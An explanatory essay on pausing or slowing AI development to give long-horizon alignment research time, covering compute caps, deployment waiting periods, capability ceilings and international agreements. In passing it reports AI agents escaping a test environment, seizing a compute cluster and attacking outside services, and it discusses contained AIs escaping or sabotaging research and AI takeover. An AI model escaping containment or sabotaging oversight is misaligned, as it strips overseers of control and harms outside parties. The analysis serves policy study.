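# Pausing or slowing AI to give slow alignment research time to finish

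## What is a slow alignment agenda, and what would it mean to move its deadline?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems, both today's and future ones more capable than people, pursue the goals their developers or users intend. In much of this work, a team trains a model, finds a fault in its behaviour, changes the training and has a result within months. Other programmes start with more basic questions, such as what it means for a machine to have a goal, and the people working on them expect the work to take decades. A *slow agenda* is an alignment research programme that will probably need many years before anyone can use its results.

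The deadline for a slow agenda is the arrival of *transformative AI*, meaning AI powerful enough that alignment research finished afterwards comes too late to matter. A programme that needs fifteen years is worth little if transformative AI arrives in four. By then it may have produced some theorems and some well-trained people, but nobody will have a method to apply to the dangerous system.

Money and staff help less than one might hope, because much of the wait is *serial time*, the calendar time that research needs however many people work on it, because each step depends on the one before. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, illustrates the distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand people could each take one of a thousand separate one-hour maths problems, so the problems do not make a thousand-hour task. Debugging a complex system is different,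 because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier attempts.

Slow agendas also tend to have few qualified researchers, and a newcomer may need years of training from one of them. Feedback is scarce too, and a theorist with a bad definition of "goal" may not find out for a decade. Some of the questions concern systems that nobody has built. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Google DeepMind employee as saying that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

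The mathematical theory of agents is one example. Textbook decision theory describes an agent that is separate from the world, knows its options and has unlimited time to calculate. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about, is much smaller than that world, and may be able to rewrite itself or build a successor. Researchers want a theory that covers such a system and, in particular, shows when its goals would survive the rewriting. They need the right definitions before they can prove theorems, and the theorems before anyone can try to connect them to a trained neural network.

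The other example lies outside computer science. Some people propose raising human intelligence, for instance by genetic selection among embryos, in the hope that smarter people would make better progress on alignment. Even if the technique worked perfectly tomorrow, the first children would need about twenty years to grow up and train, and more funding would not make them grow up faster.

### Treating the date as something people can move

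Someone choosing a research project usually takes the arrival date of transformative AI as a given. They estimate the date from forecasts and pick work they can finish before then. On that view, a fifteen-year programme is a bad choice if transformative AI is expected in four years.

The alternative is that companies and governments partly set the date. Let R be the years a programme needs, A the years until transformative AI at the present pace, and D the years of delay that policy adds. The programme finishes in time if R ≤ A + D. People usually assume that D is zero. If A is four, a programme that needs fifteen years requires a delay of eleven, which is a lot to ask, but one that needs five years requires a delay of only one. A modest delay could therefore matter a lot to some slow agendas and do nothing for others.

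Katja Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people badly underrate the possibility that D is above zero. Societies often hold back valuable technologies over worries about safety or ethics. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Human cloning has made almost no progress in any country, and this required no explicit international agreement. Grace also criticized the habit of treating a delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all. That habit is especially misleading here because a slow agenda needs only a finite number of years.

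A sceptic could reasonably object that these precedents shouldn't be given too much weight. Cloning one sheep does not make it faster to clone the next, whereas AI models now do much of the work of building their successors, and the commercial rewards are already visible. The precedents do show that when a technology arrives depends on what people choose. How large D could be for AI is a separate and harder question.

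### Four things people call slowing down

A *pause* stops work on improving the most capable models for a set time or until a condition is met. A six-month pause that everyone observes moves the deadline by at most six months. It may move it by less, because unused chips and ideas accumulate during the pause and progress can jump when it ends, an effect known as overhang.

A *slowdown* reduces the rate at which AI capabilities improve without halting progress. If transformative AI is two years away at today's pace, halving the pace from now on adds two years, but if it is six months away, the same policy adds only six months. A slowdown that starts early therefore adds more time than an equally strict one that starts late.

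In the 2026 debate, the usual word for a slowdown is "pacing". Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls the term vague and proposes an if-then version. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks. If a company crossed one of those thresholds, government incentives would push it to shift chips and staff towards spreading existing AI more widely or towards safety work. IFP adds that "paced" AI might still improve much faster than it does now. A policy can therefore give a slow agenda more time even while AI progress speeds up, as long as transformative AI arrives later than it would have without the policy.

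A *conditional halt* is a pause that ends when a test is passed rather than on a set date. Grace counts it as a form of slowing down in which researchers stop a category of work until they can be strongly confident that it is safe, which for some systems might mean never resuming. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme for AI developers, ties the halt to tests for dangerous capabilities, and cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The length of the delay depends on the condition. If a company can pass the test after three weeks of extra training, slow research gains only three weeks. A requirement to understand how a system's goals behave as it grows more capable could hold the deadline back until the slow research is done, which makes a halt with this condition the most promising form for slow agendas,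 if governments could enforce it for long enough.

The fourth measure, delaying only the release, does not move the deadline, so it gives a fifteen-year research programme no extra time. The company withholds the finished model from customers, but its staff can still use it to write code, run experiments and build the next model. The chips that would have served customers may be freed for research. Unreleased models can also do damage. IFP describes how, in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. A release delay can still protect the public from misuse and give other companies time to patch their software.

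Proposals for the other three measures nearly always involve *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. *Compute governance* means steering AI development by counting, limiting or inspecting chips and their use. Governments can roughly track where chips go because a leading model needs tens of thousands or more, which fill large buildings and draw a great deal of electricity, and because very few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. Governments cannot track new ideas for training models this way, since an idea can cross a border in an email. Grace listed cutting the supply of compute as one option in 2022. IFP's more recent recommendations include tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, better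 records of chip sales, and the construction of a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify. The weakness of compute governance is that a fixed cap loosens over time as better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

### From six months in 2023 to "pacing" in 2026

The first widely noticed call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* noted that some supposed signatories denied involvement. No leading company announced a pause in response.

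Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra months. Models in 2023 could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, and Amodei compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That objection is strong for research that needs capable models to experiment on, but much weaker for work on the theory of agents or human intelligence, which could have gone ahead without any models.

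Later proposals asked for far more than six months. In 2024 the campaign group ControlAI proposed a twenty-year ban on building *superintelligence*, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, and other groups drafted treaties in 2025. On 22 October 2025 more than 800 public figures and AI experts signed a statement against superintelligence, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). A newsletter from CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, later put the number of signatories above 50,000, including five Nobel laureates. The signatories wanted a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, along with strong public support. This is a conditional halt with no end date and a very demanding condition.

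Until July 2026, most of the pressure had come from outside the companies. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, and later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

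A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counted over 1,200 signatories, and the total soon passed 1,300. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Many of the signatories were senior, but according to a rough tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

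The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. Their only request was that Washington back work with other countries on the technology and rules that would let governments pace automated AI development on purpose. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates a halt, thought the wording understated the danger and doubted that the "security measures" it mentioned would hold back machines that improve themselves. Mowshowitz defended the ambiguity as necessary to get so many people to sign, which seems right as a reading of the politics. The signatories gave three purposes for gaining time: addressing emerging risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight. Long-run alignment research might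 fit under the first of these, but the signatories did not mention it explicitly.

By September some leaders wanted an immediate slowdown. In a letter of 4 September, which the New York State Assembly (2026) posted, the state lawmakers behind three frontier AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate on pacing and called it probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. In an essay published the same month, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. In mid-September CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cited an expert who thought that agreement might be harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

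OpenAI's leaders followed in November with their own proposals. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Pachocki wanted shared limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarised the plan as requiring developers to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. This amounts to a series of conditional halts, each lasting until the required safeguards are ready.

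### How fast the deadline is approaching

METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish in far less than ten hours. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements and added tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially and gives the doubling time on METR's original plot as four months.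 At that rate, the horizon grows eightfold each year.

Most of those tasks involve software, and progress on them may not carry over to the kind of judgment that slow research needs. METR also tried some tasks that require such judgment. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reported. So the models that are bringing the deadline closer are not yet much help with the parts of a slow agenda that are hardest to check.

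There is also evidence that AI progress is speeding up. In the autumn, METR studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. But IFP notes that benchmarks run by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August.

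According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028. A simple METR model projects that over 99% of AI research tasks will be automated in 2032. Both dates are much less than fifteen years away, though neither is a forecast of transformative AI itself. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 2.8-fold in six months, the length of the pause that campaigners asked for in 2023.

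## How much time can companies or a single government buy?

Larsen and Dean (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a measure slows AI development only if it reduces an input, such as compute or labour (human or automated), or makes developers use their inputs less efficiently. Both belong to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that has done much of the published modelling of how long particular measures would delay transformative AI. Most of the group's estimates are weeks or months. The largest, for a strict limit on research compute, is about a year.

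### What each measure takes away

A halt to frontier training stops companies from using compute to build better models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in the week after the employees' open letter of July 2026, describes a simple way to enforce one. The government would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers and to leave idle whatever the customers don't use. A little progress would continue, because staff could still find more efficient ways to run existing models, and a company that saw the halt coming could generate training data in advance and use it later. The group regards a halt as a stopgap until the government can manage something more flexible.

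A weaker version would set a minimum share for outside customers. The AI Futures Project suggests 70%, plus 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. The company would keep earning money, so it would have less reason to fight the rule. But it could get around the rule through its customers. An outside firm could use the model to produce training data and sell it back, or the company could train on its logs of customers' conversations. The group would ban both and send in auditors with extensive access.

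The delay from moving compute to safety research depends on which activity gives up the compute. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that wants more chips for safety work. In the model, new capabilities arrive later if the company takes the chips from capability research, but on the same dates as before if it takes them from customers. A rule that only sets a minimum amount of compute for safety research might therefore cause no delay.

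A cap on research compute avoids that problem because it limits capability research directly. Larsen and Dean propose limiting it to 15% of a company's compute, including experiments, data generation, training, and running AI models that help with any of these. The hypothetical company in their example starts out using 64% of its compute for capability research and only 19% for serving customers. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify it and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Classification is the weak point because a lot of safety work also makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean would count mixed work as capability research, which is strict but hard to exploit.

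A waiting period restricts the quality of AI labour rather than the amount of compute. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that developers should not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later models for the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how this might work. The developer gives an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies one exact version of the model. For the next X days, staff may use that version only for safety testing. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90. Training can continue in the meantime, because a ban on training would create an overhang of algorithmic ideas and give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer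 delay, in which only models trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.

A ceiling on capability is a score that models may not exceed. Each company decides which inputs to cut back to stay below it. The ceiling doesn't slow development until models come near it.

### From a restriction to a date

To estimate a delay, a modeller needs an account of how progress depends on its inputs. Most models of this kind track *effective compute*, which is the computing power in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Efficiency improves through research, and research needs both workers to think of ideas and chips to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple version that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, devised:

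*speed of software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45*

Suppose the company in Larsen and Dean's example cuts research from 64% to 15% of its compute, leaving 23% of its former research compute. Since 0.23^0.45 is about 0.52, software progress would run at roughly half speed if the amount of labour stayed the same. At a company where AI does most of the research, labour would fall too, because the AI workers run on chips that count towards the cap. If labour shrank in the same proportion, progress would drop to 23% of its former speed. A cap therefore slows progress more as companies automate more of their research.

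A waiting period affects only the labour term. With a 60-day wait, the AI part of the workforce is always about 60 days out of date. This lag reduces labour only a little while models improve slowly, but by a lot once they improve fast.

The AI Futures Project's model is more elaborate, but it contains the same loop of *recursive self-improvement*, in which better models speed up research and faster research produces better models. The modeller runs the loop with and without the restriction and compares the dates on which the simulated AI reaches some milestone. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before the "intelligence explosion", the period when this loop drives very rapid progress. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they would use it to set up something more durable.

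A cap on research compute works better the more recent progress came from chips. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips too, and that accounting for those chips brings AI's share below 50%. If Tadepalli is right, limits on research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure implies. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact exponents in the formula.

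*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds a much larger effect using a different approach. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. If the horizon has to grow from 16 hours to about 2,000, roughly a working year, it must double seven times. That would take 28 months at four months per doubling. The slowdown would lengthen each doubling to eight months and the total to 56, a delay of more than two years.

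There are two reasons to discount this. First, someone would have to hold back the growth of compute for the whole period, which is a much bigger undertaking than a rule about how companies use the chips they have. Second, the model rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves its own software fast enough to keep accelerating without more chips. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable. Most supporters of pacing worry about such a singularity, and if it is possible, slower chip growth would buy less time than the model implies.

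### Why a waiting period compounds

Staff keep working with the previous model during a waiting period, so the company loses only the extra help that the new one would have given. If the wait lasts w days and research with the old model runs at a fraction r of its speed with the new one, each wait delays the next model by about w × (1 − r) days. If w is 60 and r is 0.75, the next model arrives 15 days late. Its successor starts 15 days late and is delayed another 15 days by a second wait, so it arrives 30 days late. The delay keeps growing for as long as the rule applies, and it grows faster once each model is a bigger improvement on the last, because r falls.

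Postponing a single training run has no such effect. In November 2026 Anthropic decided to delay its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Its researchers could keep testing ideas on existing models in the meantime. When the run starts, it can use the better algorithms found by then, which makes up for most of the lost progress. The decision doesn't add a new delay to later models.

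Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate both effects. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately ran the latest version of that model and looked at superintelligence (ASI).

| Measure | What arrives later | Delay | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait of 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
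| Wait of 60–90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| Wait of 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| Wait of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
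| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 15% cap on research compute | Intelligence explosion | about a year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. The 60–90 day estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small model improvement as well as big releases. The 14-day estimates assume that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. The two sets of results agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same model. If the model is wrong about how much AI labour matters, every waiting-period figure in the table is wrong in the same direction.

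The delays compound modestly. A 14-day wait delays full automation of AI research by about one wait and superintelligence by about 2.6 waits. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calculated a longer delay of 84 days by hand, by multiplying 14 days by six generations of models. His calculation assumes no progress during each wait (r = 0). Gould and Bostock get less than half as much because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

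Longer waits seem to produce slightly less delay per day of waiting, with 2.6 days in the 14-day case and 2.1 in the 60-day case. If the ratio stayed near two, the nine-month lag would delay superintelligence by about a year and a half. A delay closer to a year might be a safer guess, though either figure is an extrapolation well beyond the waits that Gould and Bostock report.

That would put a nine-month lag in the same range as a 15% cap. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, AI Futures Project researchers elifland and romeo (2026) similarly judged caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better, though they said they might change their minds. A cap slows progress at once, while a lag allows faster progress at first and slows it more once models are highly capable. Leaving politics aside, the researchers would use both.

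### What one company can do alone

Anthropic has made two voluntary commitments of this kind. Besides the pretraining delay, it will wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to help improve future models. Amodei called this "a first small step" and an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the wait could grow over time.

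Amodei also called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This is compatible with Lifland's estimate of two to three days. Six weeks is a large share of one company's lead over its competitors, and so a real commercial sacrifice, but the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

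Several critics thought the steps were far too small. Gould and Bostock compared them with Amodei's own statement in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait yields about four months. Lifland welcomed the 14 days, partly as practice for stricter rules, but wanted a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to the strategy behind the steps. Anthropic hopes to stay near the front so that competitors copy its safety practices, but Mowshowitz considers those practices "woefully inadequate" and therefore not worth speeding up the race for.

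Häggström took the harshest view, arguing that someone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Amodei answers that a stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The critics are right about the size of the steps, but a much bigger sacrifice by one company might not directly buy much more time. If Anthropic stopped altogether and its nearest competitor was three months behind, the frontier would stop advancing for about three months. Häggström supports a campaign called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", and raising awareness would probably matter more than the stop itself. A company that stopped could buy years only by persuading others to stop too, or by alarming a government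 into making them stop.

### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits that would rise only once safeguards were in place. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as adding that the limits could rise with confidence in safety measures and "as human capabilities grow". Taken literally, the second condition would make research on increasing human intelligence one way to raise the limits.

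A limit that rises only after a demanding test can still hold for years, so Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, seems too quick to call OpenAI's plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His worry is reasonable if each company judges whether it has passed its own test.

The suggested measure is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its *loss* is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of eight means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods only harness the intelligence gained by training a good predictor on very large amounts of data, so progress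 should be tracked by how well models predict. Companies could adopt common perplexity limits and promise not to go below each one until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but thought that, as a basis for limits, it missed much of what makes models capable and was easy to game. Loss describes a model straight after pretraining, before companies use reinforcement learning to teach it to write code or solve scientific problems. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. A company that had reached the limit on loss could put more compute into this second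 stage.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much this loophole matters by comparing models with public weights. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity before later training, scores on a broad capability index still rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading companies' private models, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. If transformative AI were two years away, that would delay it by up to two years, which is longer than any estimate in the table. But Ivanov doubts that the result will carry over cleanly. Companies under a cap would put all their effort into the methods it still allows, and progress there could speed up.

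The date a ceiling starts to bind is also hard to predict. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If a ceiling were set at a loss 0.1 below the current level, models would take four and a half years to reach it at the old rate but less than eight months at the new one.

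### How far ahead the United States is

A government can slow all its own companies at once, so none of them has to fear a domestic competitor. Foreign competitors then limit how long the slowdown can last. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that the US led China by about four to eight months in raw capabilities, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted.

The difference comes from copying. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of US models, a technique called *distillation*, and use algorithms that US researchers discovered. If US progress stopped, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy. Together, the two estimates imply that Chinese progress would slow to between one third and two thirds of its present speed, since advances that normally take four to eight months would take twelve.

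A more recent estimate is broadly consistent with a typical lead of four to eight months. Amodei wrote in late November that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which is closer to an upper bound than an average. But his estimate doesn't address how much Chinese progress depends on copying, which is the weakest part of the one-year estimate. If Chinese companies could keep up their present pace without new US models, a US halt would gain only those four to eight months.

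The US lead over China may also be better measured in compute than in months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important US advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, because AI systems that do research run on chips, so more chips mean more researchers. In Greenblatt's formula, nine times the research compute with equal labour makes software progress about 2.7 times as fast. If the US let China catch up, it could therefore pull ahead again.

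Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while US companies keep theirs separate. If three US companies split the American total equally, each would have only three times as many chips as China, and the speed advantage would fall to a factor of about 1.6. The argument also depends on export controls continuing to work.

Racing also carries a security risk. The AI Futures Project notes that US companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so China might obtain a superhuman model soon after a US company built it. Time spent on security could leave the US with a larger lead when it matters. A domestic slowdown therefore helps China less than it first appears to, at least if companies do improve their security in the meantime.

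The US could probably keep its lead over China with a 60–90 day waiting period, which would delay US developers by about 3.5 to 5 months by the later milestone. A 15% cap would use up roughly the whole one-year lead. The government could lift either rule if China came close to overtaking, as the AI Futures Project recommends, but the delay would then end whether or not the research was finished. In the earlier inequality, R ≤ A + D, a single government can raise D to about one year, which is enough for the five-year programme in that example but not for the fifteen-year one.

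Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether that is enough. Amodei believes the risks can become very small with the right choices, and his second essay says little about international coordination. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. If he is right, the slowdown has to last many years, far longer than the US lead, and would probably need China's cooperation.

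## How much time could an international agreement buy, and what limits it?

A US slowdown can last only until China catches up, so an agreement with China would remove the tightest limit on its length. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that even a US-China deal would hold for only a couple of years before a developer in a third country reached the frontier, unless the two powers also enforced it everywhere else. With worldwide enforcement, their proposed agreement would keep AI capabilities frozen for decades if necessary. The AI Futures Project's rival proposal, Plan A, aims for about ten years. These are the designers' targets, and a real agreement might fall short of them for several reasons.

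### MIRI's halt

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work there. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition, run its executive council and press other countries to join, with sanctions if persuasion failed.

The agreement limits the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is low by recent standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. People could keep using existing models.

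The coalition would also gather AI chips into monitored facilities, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and would need continuing physical access to the data centres until engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring for the chips themselves.

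The most controversial part of the proposed agreement is a ban on research into better general-purpose AI algorithms and into anything that would help people evade verification. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives decentralized training, which spreads one training run over many sites, as an example of research that would help evasion. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, few enough for inspectors to interview. *Verifying Restrictions* deliberately leaves open exactly which research to ban. The ban could cover some slow alignment agendas, since a good theory of how agents reason might also suggest a better way to build them.

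The halt would last until the dangers had passed. Possible conditions for lifting it include that the alignment field has been solving its problems for years and that there is an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think five years might substantially reduce the risk but might not be enough. They would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can end early than for a short one that leaders have to extend.

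### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own proposal, *AI 2040*, as a year-by-year story. In it, the US and China make a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group thinks superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

The deal begins with both governments declaring their chips and stopping all new training runs while they negotiate. They then move almost all of their chips into licensed data centres where each side can audit the other. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes what happens next in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Companies resume training in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. The companies must publish their research, which makes cheating easier to spot. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising at about the level of the best human experts. Vast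 numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside data centres that they cannot leave. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over things such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence soon follows.

In the inequality R ≤ A + D, Plan A makes the delay, D, about ten years, one year less than the fifteen-year programme needed when transformative AI was four years away. This estimate assumes that the data centres are secure. If expert-level AIs could escape or sabotage the research, the effective deadline would be in the mid-2030s and the deal would have gained about five years. Plan A does, however, let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

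Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the Plan A scenario, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he and his co-authors see a 5–20% chance of something like it happening. Even if it does, he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He also doubts that a decade would be enough if only humans did the research.

The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a full shutdown like MIRI's, which it calls Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the group as saying that a shutdown is better if the deal is stable and more capable AI would not do much for safety research, while Plan A is better if the deal is fragile and more capable AI would help. A large part of the disagreement over the two plans is therefore about how long a deal could last. Nate Soares of MIRI prefers the shutdown, and in a comment collected in Mowshowitz's *Introduction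 for and Reactions to Plan A*, he predicts that people working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers.

### Treaties decay

Defenders of Plan A cite the history of arms control. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, lasted about thirty years. Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran took effect in 2016, and the United States left it in 2018. Alexander concludes that the world should get what it wants from an AI deal within a decade or two.

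Two examples are weak evidence, and they differ by a factor of more than ten. Some treaties have lasted longer, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970. But a treaty can stay in force and have little effect. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre in Sweden, major powers blocked a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. Other agreements stall between signature and ratification. Using a database of 128 arms control agreements, the centre found 33 states that had signed the Arms Trade Treaty but not ratified it. The Iran deal's negotiators avoided this problem by designing it not to need the US Senate's approval, which presumably also made the deal easier to abandon.

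The centre takes some hope from the ban on cluster munitions. In 2007 a group of states gave up on a deadlocked UN forum, committed themselves to a goal before negotiating and set a two-year deadline. This worked because the group could go ahead without the countries that objected. But neither the US nor China has joined the ban, and an AI agreement would be useless without them.

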